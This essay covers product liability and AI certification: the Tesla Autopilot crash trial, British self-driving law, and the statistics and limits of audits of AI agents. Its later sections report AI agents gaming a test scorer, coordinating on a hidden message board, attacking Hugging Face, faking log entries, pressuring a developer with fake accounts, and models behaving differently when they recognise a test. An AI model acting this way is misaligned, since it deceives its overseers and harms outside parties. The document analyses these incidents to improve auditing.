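A new car can go on sale in the United States without any outside body having examined it, whereas the card networks required an outside assessor to look at a merchant's systems. Under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, the maker itself certifies, on a label attached to the car, that the car meets every federal safety standard. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the standards, buys some cars to test after they go on sale, and can order a recall if it finds a violation or a safety defect. Unlike the FAA, which approves aircraft designs, NHTSA does not approve car designs in advance.

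The label covers only the subjects on which NHTSA has written a standard. In 2019 no federal standard covered driver assistance, meaning software that steers and controls speed while a human watches the road. In 2024 NHTSA adopted a standard for automatic emergency braking in new cars, and originally gave makers until 2029 to meet it.

The 1966 act also preserves injury claims by providing that compliance with a federal standard "does not exempt a person from liability at common law". The U.S. Supreme Court recognized an exception in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), where it barred a claim that a 1987 Honda should have had an airbag, because regulators had deliberately let makers choose among several kinds of restraint. The exception is narrow, and a maker of driver-assistance software could hardly use it in 2019, when there was no federal rule that a jury's verdict could conflict with.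 For the same reason, a Florida presumption similar to the Texas one gave such a maker little help.

### The crash on Card Sound Road

George McGee bought a Tesla Model S in early 2019, partly to help with his 100-mile drive from Boca Raton to Key Largo. Its Autopilot software kept the car in its lane and at a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. On the night of April 25, he was driving toward a T-shaped intersection on Card Sound Road, a mostly unlit two-lane road. Autopilot limited the speed there to 45 miles per hour, but McGee pressed the accelerator and took the car to 62. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran the stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. Benavides Leon died, and Angulo was badly hurt.

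McGee told the emergency operator that he had been looking down. He later acknowledged that he was responsible for driving safely and knew the car would not stop for stop signs. But he also testified that he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" and expected it to stop for a parked car. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out this evidence.

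The victims' side settled a separate suit against McGee, according to Fortune (2025). Benavides Leon's sister Neima, acting for her estate, sued Tesla in 2021, and Angulo sued in 2022. Tesla's usual defense was to blame the driver, which had worked in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, where the person suing was a driver who had been drinking. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* points out that the victims in the new case were bystanders.

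### What the claimants said was wrong with Autopilot

Florida law required the claimants to prove, through expert witnesses, that Autopilot's design was defective and that the defect was a substantial cause of the harm.

They argued first that Autopilot should not have worked on that road. According to the owner's manual, the steering function was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the software let drivers switch it on elsewhere. After an earlier fatal crash, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot regulate carmakers, had recommended that makers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. Tesla did not respond. By 2019, Cadillac's Super Cruise already worked only on roads it was designed for.

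Their second complaint was that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive. It checked for hands on the wheel, and a driver who ignored enough warnings got a "strikeout", which disabled the steering function for the rest of the drive. McGee had 23 strikeouts in three months. He often got around them by pulling over, shifting into Park and then back into Drive. On his last trip he had one strikeout, and one more chime would have caused another.

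The claimants also argued that the car should have warned McGee or braked. It had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it sounded no alarm and did not use its emergency brakes. Autopilot shut itself off 1.65 seconds before the impact, giving only a visual alert.

In June 2025 Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the claims for defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation but sent the design and warning claims to a jury. Tesla had argued that McGee was the only cause of the crash. One of the claimants' experts, Mary Cummings, had conceded that she could only speculate about whether he would have picked up his phone without Autopilot. Bloom held that the claimants did not have to prove he wouldn't have, since an injury can have several substantial causes. She found that a jury could reasonably conclude that Autopilot's design had encouraged McGee to rely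 on it too much.

Tesla had no government approval to show the jury, so it relied on private standards. SAE, an engineering body, classifies Autopilot as a Level 2 system, meaning the driver must supervise it at all times and decide when to use it. In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) argued that the car met or exceeded industry standards and that no car in the world in 2019 could have prevented this crash. That argument is strong on braking, especially since McGee's foot was on the accelerator, but weaker on road restrictions and driver monitoring. Tesla complained that the claimants' experts had not named a single car with all the features they wanted, but one defect is enough for liability, and Super Cruise was already limited to certain roads and used a camera to watch the driver.

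### Getting the crash data

When a Tesla crashes, its computer compresses its camera and sensor data into a file called a snapshot and sends it to the company. Tesla can turn the snapshot into a video that shows what the car detected and how it responded. The claimants began asking for this material in May 2023.

Tesla said it had searched its servers under two identifiers, one for the car's computer and one for the trip, and found other data but no snapshot. It concluded that the car had never sent one. In May 2024 it told the court that it had no more car log data to hand over. In August the claimants obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol, and both sides examined them together in October. Tesla extracted some more logs but still produced no snapshot. The claimants' experts recovered the full snapshot from the same hardware and found that the car had sent it to Tesla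 after the crash. An anonymous hacker who helped with the recovery told The Washington Post, in a story carried by The Spokesman-Review, that it was "obvious the data was there".

Tesla then admitted it had held the snapshot all along, but called this an honest oversight. The claimants alleged a cover-up, saying Tesla had talked the police investigator out of requesting the data and had tried to delete it. They asked Bloom to enter judgment against Tesla, or at least to treat Autopilot as defective without further proof.

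She refused in April 2025, in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025). The claimants had not proved bad faith, and they now had the data three months before trial. She did find that Tesla had been negligent, and ordered it to pay their costs and legal fees for the extra work. This penalty is mild compared with the one European courts will have, which will let them presume a defect when a maker withholds evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose.

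Much of the claimants' case did not depend on data from Tesla. They had McGee's admissions, the manual, Tesla's advertising and the example of Cadillac. But no witness could have told the jury that the car had detected the Tahoe and Angulo and sounded no alarm. McGee was looking at the floor, and a reconstruction from skid marks and damage cannot show what software detected. The claimants also said the logs showed the radar picking up the Tahoe from more than 350 feet away.

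The data also helped show that Autopilot was on. According to the claimants, Tesla had once said that Autopilot was not engaged before the crash. By the time of the summary judgment ruling, both sides agreed that Autopilot stays on if the driver presses the accelerator less than 20 percent of the way, and that McGee had not pressed it further. The 23 strikeouts also came from Tesla's records. Without that evidence, the jury would have heard mainly about a man who looked away from the road while using cruise control.

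The claimants were lucky that the police had kept the car's computers for five years. Without them, Tesla's mistaken statement that it had no snapshot would probably have gone unchallenged.

Other families have had similar trouble getting records from Tesla. In another Florida death case, according to Electrek, the court found that Tesla had not produced thousands of pages of records it held. Four days before a hearing on sanctions, Tesla's lawyers delivered about 123,000 pages that the judge called "virtually useless". Law360's *Tesla Faces Case-Ending Sanctions In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit* reported that in August 2026 the family of a 19-year-old woman asked a Florida court for case-ending sanctions against Tesla, alleging that it had refused to hand over records of underbody impact tests.

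### The verdict and the appeal

On August 1, 2025, the jury found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. It set compensatory damages at $129 million and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, according to Reuters' *Florida jury orders Tesla to pay $243m in 2019 autopilot crash* (2025). Tesla's share of the compensatory damages was about $42.6 million, which brought its total to about $243 million. The verdict does not oblige anyone to pay McGee's $86 million share, because he was not a defendant.

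Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) says the verdict should warn Tesla that juries may not accept its strategy of blaming the driver, but might not survive an appeal. We can't tell which of the alleged defects persuaded the jury. Tesla has argued that the court must therefore order a new trial if the evidence for any one of them was insufficient.

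Tesla's most serious complaint concerns the data dispute. Tesla says in its motion that three witnesses testified about nothing else. Bloom ultimately ruled that this evidence was irrelevant to punitive damages, but she let the claimants' lawyers argue that Tesla's handling of the data showed it knew Autopilot was defective. Cummings told reporters after the trial that she thought the jury had awarded punitive damages because of a cover-up. If she is right, the jury punished Tesla for something the claimants had not proved, according to Bloom's finding in April. But jurors had good reason to wonder why outside experts could find a file that Tesla could not.

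Punitive damages also require stronger proof, "clear and convincing" evidence of grave misconduct. In 2025, a Florida appeal court held in *Tesla v. Banner* that the family of another driver, who died while using Autopilot, could not seek punitive damages. Tesla says that the evidence in the two cases was practically the same and that a federal court applying Florida law must follow the state court.

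Bloom rejected all of this in February 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The amount is still in dispute. Before the trial, both sides agreed to limit punitive damages to three times the compensation. Tesla reads this as three times its own share, which would cut its total bill to about $172 million. The claimants read it as three times the whole $129 million, so the limit would not reduce the award, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash*.

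In July 2026 Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the federal appeals court to throw out the verdict or at least reduce the punitive damages. A Florida bill to limit the liability of makers of advanced driving systems had failed in committee in March. The Chinese technology site 快科技 reported both in *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元* (2026), relying on Electrek.

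NHTSA examined Autopilot only after Tesla had sold the cars. It concluded that the software's controls did not do enough to keep drivers attentive and that the name "Autopilot" encouraged too much trust. Tesla recalled the cars and added stronger warnings and restrictions, but it still did not confine Autopilot to the roads it was designed for. Cummings thought the new restrictions would probably have suspended McGee's access before the crash. The agency's findings helped the claimants get to trial by supporting their argument that McGee's inattention was foreseeable.

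### Britain: the insurer pays first

Parliament took a different approach and dealt first with compensating victims. Britain already requires drivers to insure against injuring other people, but the victim normally has to prove that the driver was careless. That requirement makes little sense when nobody is driving. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must compensate anyone injured, including passengers and the person in the driver's seat, and nobody has to show that the software was defective.

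The victim still has to prove that the car was driving itself at the time, that it caused the accident, and what she lost. The insurer can pay less if she was partly to blame. It owes nothing to the person in charge of the car if the accident was entirely due to their negligence in letting it drive itself when this was inappropriate. The policy can exclude the owner's own injuries if he tampered with the software or skipped an update he knew was critical to safety, but the insurer must still pay an injured pedestrian.

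After settling the amount, the insurer can claim against whoever was responsible. For a software failure that is usually the carmaker, and the insurer must prove negligence, or a defect under the Consumer Protection Act 1987. The insurer therefore faces the same hard questions as the plaintiffs in *Benavides*, but it is better placed than a bereaved family to answer them, because it can employ engineers and compare accidents across thousands of policies. It may also decide that proving a defect would cost more than the claim is worth. Its customers then bear the loss through their premiums, and the carmaker pays nothing.

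### Britain: a company that answers for the driving

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets out who is responsible for how a self-driving car drives. The maker, or another company behind the software, applies to the government for authorization. The car must be able to travel safely and legally without a person monitoring it. Ministers must publish safety principles that aim for a standard at least as high as that of careful and competent human drivers. Each authorization names an "authorised self-driving entity", which must be of good repute, financially sound and capable of meeting its obligations for as long as the cars are on the road.

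While an authorized system is driving, the person in the driver's seat generally cannot be convicted of offenses such as speeding or dangerous driving. She still needs insurance, and she must take over if the car signals her to and gives her enough time. If the car breaks traffic rules, the regulator can fine the company, order it to change the software, or suspend or withdraw the authorization, but the company is not prosecuted for the driving offense in her place. The company's main criminal risk is prosecution for giving the regulator false safety information or withholding required information, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. Prosecutors in the Boeing case, by contrast, had to use a general law against conspiracy to defraud the government.

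An authorization gives the company no immunity from civil claims. In an injury case it mainly helps the victim, because it establishes that the car is one whose insurer must pay without proof of fault. The company could cite it as evidence that the design was reasonable, but the insurer could reply that the authorization covered the system as a whole and that this version failed on this road.

Little of this is operating yet. The insurance provisions have been in force since April 2021, but they apply only to cars that the government recognizes as able to drive themselves. The authorization scheme needs detailed regulations, and ministers are aiming for the second half of 2027. They planned to start a separate permit scheme in spring 2026 for small trials of driverless taxis and buses.

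The closest American bill is the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, introduced in the House of Representatives. It would require the maker of an automated driving system to have a safety case, meaning a documented argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe. As with the existing standards, the maker would not need NHTSA's approval before selling the car. The bill concerns systems that do the driving themselves, so it would not have covered Autopilot in 2019. The safety case could be valuable to an injured person in discovery, since it would show which dangers the maker had considered and what tests it relied on.

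### The same crash under British rules

The British scheme would not have covered McGee's crash, because Autopilot requires the driver to watch the road and so does not count as self-driving. The victims would have claimed against McGee, and after his call to the emergency operator his insurer could have disputed little except the amount. British courts award far less for a death than the Florida jury did, and rarely award punitive damages. Tesla might never have had to explain Autopilot's design unless the insurer sued it. One part of the 2024 act does address the problem NHTSA saw in the name "Autopilot". When the government brings it into force, it will be an offense to market driver assistance in a way likely to make people think the car can drive itself.

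The British scheme would make a bigger difference if the car had been driving itself. In Florida the families had to gather the evidence, and Tesla was still contesting the award more than seven years after the crash. In Britain the insurer would pay first and bear the delay while it tried to recover the money from the manufacturer. The regulator could demand safety information from the company without a lawsuit, and independent inspectors could investigate the crash, although their job is to learn from it rather than to assign blame.

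The dispute about data would shrink but not disappear. A pedestrian still has to prove that the car was driving itself, and the company holds the record of when the software was on. The Law Commissions, the official law reform bodies whose proposals led to the 2024 act, recommended that the company keep such data for a little over three years, slightly longer than an injured adult usually has to sue. The act lets ministers impose duties to collect and share data, and the effect will depend heavily on how they write those duties. In Florida, a rule requiring Tesla to keep data would have helped less than it seems, because Tesla had kept the snapshot but failed to find it. A victim also needs the company to be able to retrieve the file, and ideally someone outside the company would hold a copy.

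If the clinic's agent came under a law like Britain's 2018 act, the clinic's insurer would pay the patient once she showed that the agent had sent the wrong dose without human review and that the dose had caused her bleeding. The insurer would then have to get the log from the vendor and prove that the agent was defective.

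## What a certificate can attest about an AI model

Under Britain's scheme for self-driving cars, ministers can measure a car's software against a careful and competent human driver. No law sets a comparable benchmark for an AI agent that answers patients' messages, so a certifier must first decide what to attest. The certificate could cover the company's management process, whether its controls worked over a period, one version's results on certain tests, or a level of risk. Each of these needs different evidence and, after an accident, bears on a different legal question.

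### Four kinds of statement

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets out how an organization should manage AI. To earn a certificate, a company needs an AI policy, staff responsible for it, a procedure for assessing how its systems could affect people, and regular internal audits. The certifier reads the documents, interviews staff and checks a sample of records, but does not have to test any model. TÜV Rheinland did similar work when it approved PIP's quality system.

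If the patient sued the vendor for negligence, such a certificate would be modest evidence of care. It would hardly matter to a defect claim, because a company with excellent procedures can still ship a bad agent. Certification could also hurt the vendor, because the standard calls for a written risk assessment. If the vendor listed a misstated dose as a risk and then added no check, the patient's lawyer would show the jury that page.

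For a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant examines a company's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report covers whether they worked over a period, usually three months to a year. The accountant might pick 25 of the year's software changes, check whether someone approved each one before release, and list any that were not. The report is formally an accountant's opinion, but customers treat it as a certificate.

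Negligence depends on what a company did, so a jury learns more from evidence that controls worked than from evidence that they existed on paper. But the audit period has to include the day of the harm, and the controls have to address the danger that caused it. Every SOC 2 report covers security, while accurate processing is optional. If an AI system recommended a wrong dose, a report that left out accurate processing would contain no evidence about the vendor's controls against that error.

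A test result is the most useful of these statements in a defect claim because it concerns the product itself. The certifier needs an exact description of the version, the test messages, the rule for scoring answers, and every result. The patient's lawyer would ask whether the agent that wrote to the patient was the tested version and whether any test resembled the patient's message. If one did and the agent failed it, the vendor can hardly claim it didn't know of the danger.

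Patients and insurers would most like a certificate to state the risk, for example that the agent causes fewer than one serious injury per million messages. To support that claim, the certifier needs test results, evidence that the tests resemble real use, an estimate of how often a wrong message injures someone, and some reason to think it has overlooked nothing important. Even a reliable figure would not decide most design claims, because courts in most states ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. An agent that errs once in a million messages could still be defective if copying the dose from the record would have prevented the error at almost no cost. The figure would count for more under California's test, which weighs a design's benefits against its risks.

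### What 5,000 clean tests can show

Suppose a certifier sends the clinic's agent 5,000 test messages about doses and gets 5,000 correct answers. The agent's failure rate may still be above zero, because an agent that rarely fails can answer them all correctly by luck. If it fails with probability p on each message, and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures is (1 − p)^5,000. Statisticians usually look for the p at which this chance falls to 0.05. Here that is about 3/5,000, or 0.06 percent, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate, and for any long run without failures it is about three divided by the number of trials.

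A rate of 0.06 percent still allows about 600 wrong doses in a million messages, or six a year at a clinic that sends 10,000 messages a year. The true rate may be far lower, but 5,000 tests are too few to show that. An agent that fails once in 10,000 messages has a 61 percent chance of passing them all. To bring the upper bound down to one in 10,000, the certifier needs 30,000 tests without a failure, and for one in a million, three million. Testing on that scale is feasible for doses, since a program can compare each answer with the record, but not for advice on whether chest pain can wait until Monday, where a doctor would have to judge every answer.

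If the certifier writes 50 questions and rewords each one a hundred times, the 5,000 messages are not fully independent and may amount to only 50 real trials of what the agent can handle. The bound on the failure rate would then rise to about 6 percent. Repeated attempts also distort the result. An agent that fails 0.06 percent of the time has only a 5 percent chance of a clean run, but a vendor that tries ten times with fresh messages has a 40 percent chance of at least one clean run. A certifier that reports only the clean run would mislead everyone who relies on the certificate.

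The bound also holds only if the tests resemble actual use. Suppose one message in a hundred concerns a dose the doctor changed that week, and the agent gets 5 percent of those wrong and all others right. It will send 500 wrong doses per million messages. If the certifier drew its test cases only from stable prescriptions, the agent would pass every test, and the calculated bound would shrink as tests were added while the real failure rate stayed the same.

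### How far a certificate should move a court

After an injury, the court already knows that something went wrong and has to decide what the certificate adds. Consider a hypothetical group of 20,000 AI systems, half of them safe and half unsafe. One safe system in a hundred injures somebody, and one unsafe system in ten does. Then 100 safe and 1,000 unsafe systems injure somebody, so the probability that a system that has injured somebody is unsafe is 1,000 in 1,100, or 91 percent.

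Now suppose that certifiers approve 95 percent of the safe systems and 60 percent of the unsafe ones. Among the systems that caused harm, 95 safe ones and 600 unsafe ones have a certificate. A court that learns the harmful system was certified should lower its estimate of the probability that the system was unsafe from 91 percent to 86 percent (600 in 695). The certificate is evidence that the system was safe, but the accident is much stronger evidence that it was unsafe.

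The result depends heavily on how many unsafe systems get through. With everything else the same, the estimates are:

| Unsafe systems that get a certificate | Chance that a certified system that caused harm was unsafe |
|---|---|
| 60% | 86% |
| 30% | 76% |
| 10% | 51% |
| 1% | 10% |

A certifier would have to reject nine in ten unsafe systems before its certificate brought the chance that the system was unsafe close to even. So a defendant who relies on a certificate should expect the other side to ask how many applicants the certifier has refused. The certificate also matters more when the accident is weak evidence that the system was unsafe. If unsafe systems caused harm only twice as often as safe ones, the accident would suggest a 67 percent chance that the system was unsafe, and the certificate would lower that to 56 percent.

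A refusal is far more informative in this example. Among the systems that caused harm, certifiers had refused 5 safe ones and 400 unsafe ones, so almost 99 percent of these 405 systems were unsafe. American courts similarly give more weight to a violation of safety rules than to compliance with them. But a missing certificate doesn't imply a refusal, since many companies will never apply.

No court would decide a case on such percentages alone. A log showing that the agent retrieved "one" and wrote "two" is evidence about the specific agent and message, and it would outweigh any statement about certified systems in general.

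### What changes after the test

A vendor can alter an agent's behavior without altering the model itself. It can change the standing instructions, the filters on inputs and outputs, the sources the system searches, the tools it can use, or the rules that send some users to a different model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of the most advanced AI developers, calls this configuration drift.

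The proposal describes two related mistakes an auditor may make. The auditor may examine a company's best-behaved product and miss a riskier one, such as a version for a particular customer. The auditor may also examine parts that are safe separately but unsafe when combined. For example, a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may still do harm inside a program that chains many tool calls.

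Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit finding list its assumptions and lapse automatically when one no longer holds. This would be fairer than the card networks' practice of judging compliance after a theft, because the vendor would know in advance which changes end its certificate. The patient's lawyer would only have to compare two version numbers to check whether the certificate still applied.

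A certifier can also define its subject so narrowly that the certificate means little. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, gives the example of a 2021 New York City law on audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much. The group warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people.

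### Models that recognize a test

In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars whose software recognized emissions tests and ran the full pollution controls only during them. Volkswagen's engineers had written that code, and investigators could find it. An AI model may learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it, and investigators would then have no specific line of code to look for.

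A British test shows how hard it is to tell why a model behaves well when tested. The UK government's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5, a model from the American developer Anthropic, to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had real internet access and ran without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, it went beyond the test and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). It used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this is because they were better trained or because they were aware of the test.

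A certifier would record the same result whether training or awareness explains it. The result is a fair guide to how the models behave in use if training is the explanation, but nearly worthless if awareness is. There are also too few runs, because even if a newer model completed the same 43 without a violation, the upper bound on its failure rate would be about 7 percent.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that models' awareness of being evaluated may be more common than the company believes. In March, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models and reviews developers' safety claims, had raised this as its main disagreement with an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by a model.

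Models can also make the opposite mistake and take real systems for simulated ones. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

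The statistical calculation has to leave out tests that the model recognizes as tests. If the clinic's agent recognized 4,000 of the 5,000 test messages and took special care with them, only the other 1,000 would be informative, and the upper bound would rise from 0.06 to 0.3 percent. But the certifier doesn't know which 1,000 those are. This is probably a minor problem for wrong doses, because a model that misreads a record does so by mistake and may well make the same mistake in a test. It is a serious problem for any claim that a model won't deceive people or work around restrictions.

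A certifier can make a test harder to recognize by replaying real messages from the clinic's past, or by creating fictitious patients who write through the ordinary portal at times the vendor doesn't know. Brundage and colleagues recommend test environments where the company can't watch or influence the tests, which also stops the company from tuning the system to pass them.

### A statement about risk: METR's October review

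In its August report, Anthropic assessed its own models and concluded that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning the models' pursuit of aims that nobody intended. It argued, among other things, that its models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit much of the harm from any remaining misalignment. It rated these claims in words such as "unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely", so an insurer could not turn them into a figure.

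In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

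Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version suggested to them that its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would think.

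The reason a model's risk is low matters as much as the level. A finding that a model is safe because it can't do much won't apply to a more capable successor, but a finding that it is safe because its safeguards work may. An insurer told only that the risk is low would not know which case it was covering. A certificate about risk should therefore include the reasons for its finding. METR's review does, which makes it more useful than most certificates.

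Outside reviewers can also agree with a company about the level of risk but disagree about the evidence, or about whether a model has crossed a threshold. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion that another risk, from AI that automates AI research, was "very low". In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but judged it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

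By then METR had far better access. In October Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same internal tools as its own risk team and kept no veto over their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic did keep a right to redact, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to keep secrets from other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and a table of what it could and could not discuss.

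Readers of that assessment have to take METR's word for the reasoning. The redactions would matter less in a lawsuit, because discovery covers confidential evidence too, and the court can bar the other side from publishing it. The patient's lawyer should ask for the certifier's full report, including anything the vendor redacted.

### Who paid, and with whose tools: METR's August inquiry

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. METR sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, to OpenAI's offices for six days to investigate, and reported the findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

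The test, ExploitGym, told each agent to break into a program and capture a hidden "flag". Its creators estimated that the agents could not solve 30 to 40 percent of the tasks by the intended route, according to the Italian technology company noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. An agent stuck on an impossible task set up a message board on OpenAI's internal network. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other used it to share ways of cheating, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The attack was mainly aimed at learning how the test's automatic scorer worked in order to fool it, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators.

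METR took no fee, as is its policy. But the investigators had to use AI to read about 1,300 very long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages from the board. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI supplied the computing free of charge, worth about $400,000 at its public prices. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. It had taken part in the incident and accounted for roughly 5 percent of the activity.

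METR wrote that it "cannot rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol lied" in some of its analysis. An agent had sent Hugging Face a malicious change to its code with a harmless description, and the AI analyst's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had a second AI agent check the account, it said that the first had perhaps overstated the problem. The investigators found no specific evidence that either had misled them on purpose, but an AI assistant that plays down its findings is a problem for an auditor even if it does not intend to mislead.

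OpenAI also set the limits of the inquiry. It chose the dates, and the investigators concentrated on July 7 to 13, although agents had used unauthorized message boards in training since May and went on to compromise OpenAI's own systems after July 13. The inquiry did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards worked. The investigators could not question the internal model behind most of the activity, because OpenAI had withdrawn it after the incident. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though METR said no redaction affected its conclusions except as noted in the report.

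METR was much more independent than TÜV Rheinland was at PIP, since it was not paid and published its own doubts. But it depended on OpenAI for access, data and computing, which gives an assessor a reason to stay on good terms with the company, even if it never acts on it. Anyone who relied on the report in court would also have to concede that it could support a finding about what the agents did that week, but very little about whether OpenAI had been careful.

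The inquiry also found false entries in more than 7 percent of the transcripts. Agents had worked out how to run one command while making it look as if they had run another. The fakes the investigators found were small and easy to spot, and no agent managed to edit the master copy. The agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people and were mainly trying to get past a scorer that they wrongly thought would check their methods. Still, a patient's lawyer can't assume that a log is accurate if the agent could write to it.

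### How deep an audit goes

The two METR reports were based on very different amounts of access, so readers need a way to judge how much to rely on each. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose.

| Level | Time and estimated cost | What the auditors rely on | What they can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Tests through the ordinary software interface, some internal documents, and the company's word | Gaps between the documents and actual practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
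| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Partial access to the system's internals, samples of logs, staff interviews, and repeats of the company's own tests | Problems in whatever they did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to models, records and staff, with continuous monitoring | Very elaborate deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
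| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Several independent teams, tamper-evident records, and unannounced inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

The proposal describes AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommends it as a minimum for all frontier AI, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 the authors thought that AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if companies and funders invested heavily. Some of the authors work for organizations that assess or insure AI systems, which would gain business if the proposal were widely adopted.

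By these definitions, METR's October review falls short of AAL-1, because the reviewers read a report but did no testing. The August inquiry had the raw records but lasted six days. METR's current access at Anthropic looks more like AAL-2, although the right to redact limits what outsiders can conclude from it.

Auditors at AAL-1 and AAL-2 can find mistakes and sloppiness, but they assume that the company is not deceiving them. PIP and Boeing both misled the people who checked them, so a certifier at AAL-2 could not have been sure of finding the truth in either case. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company must pay the auditors, a condition that TÜV Rheinland would not have met.

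Under the proposal, if a company denies access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors do. Without that rule, a vendor could withhold its worst test results and still receive a certificate that was accurate about everything the certifier saw.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that auditing of this kind can work yet. She was one of the investigators at OpenAI but writes for herself. She argues that companies don't make standardized claims that anyone could check, that nobody has settled how to measure the risk of losing control of powerful AI, and that developers may have trained their models to do well on the published tests. If she is right, even an auditor with full access would have no standard to audit against. Her objection is much stronger for certificates about catastrophic risk than for one covering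 the clinic's agent, because people can agree on what a wrong dose is.

Cost is the bigger obstacle for the clinic. Few clinics could spend $300,000 on an audit, so the vendor would have to commission one and spread the expense over its customers. The certifier would then examine a standard configuration and wouldn't know how each clinic uses it, including whether a nurse reads the messages.

### A model certificate for the clinic's agent

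One way around this is a two-part certificate that combines the vendor's long audit of the agent with a short, cheap check of how the clinic has set it up. The figures in this example are invented.

| Entry | What the certifier would record |
|---|---|
| Subject | The vendor's message agent as this clinic runs it, including which messages a nurse reads before they go out |
| Version | The developer's identifier for the model, digital fingerprints of the instructions and filters, and a list of tools and data sources |
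| Dates | Tests from March 1 to 19. The certificate lapses on September 30, or earlier if anything under "Version" changes without a repeat of the tests |
| Results | 30,000 dose questions based on the clinic's past messages, with no wrong answers, for an upper bound of 0.01 percent. One earlier attempt with four wrong answers, after which the vendor changed the instructions |
| Access and money | What the certifier asked to see and did not get, who paid its fee and its computing, and which AI models it used in the analysis |
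| Exclusions | Messages in languages other than English, advice on symptoms, and any overall judgment that the agent is safe |

Vendors would probably prefer a badge without exclusions, because it is easier to sell. What customers and courts ask for will largely determine whether private schemes such as AIUC-1, or the verifiers that California's SB 813 calls on the state to certify by 2028, issue certificates that list the version covered and what was not examined. Such certificates would help both certifiers and honest vendors. A certifier is harder to blame for something it said it did not examine, and a vendor that kept to the listed version has a clear answer if someone claims after an accident that it must have been out of compliance.

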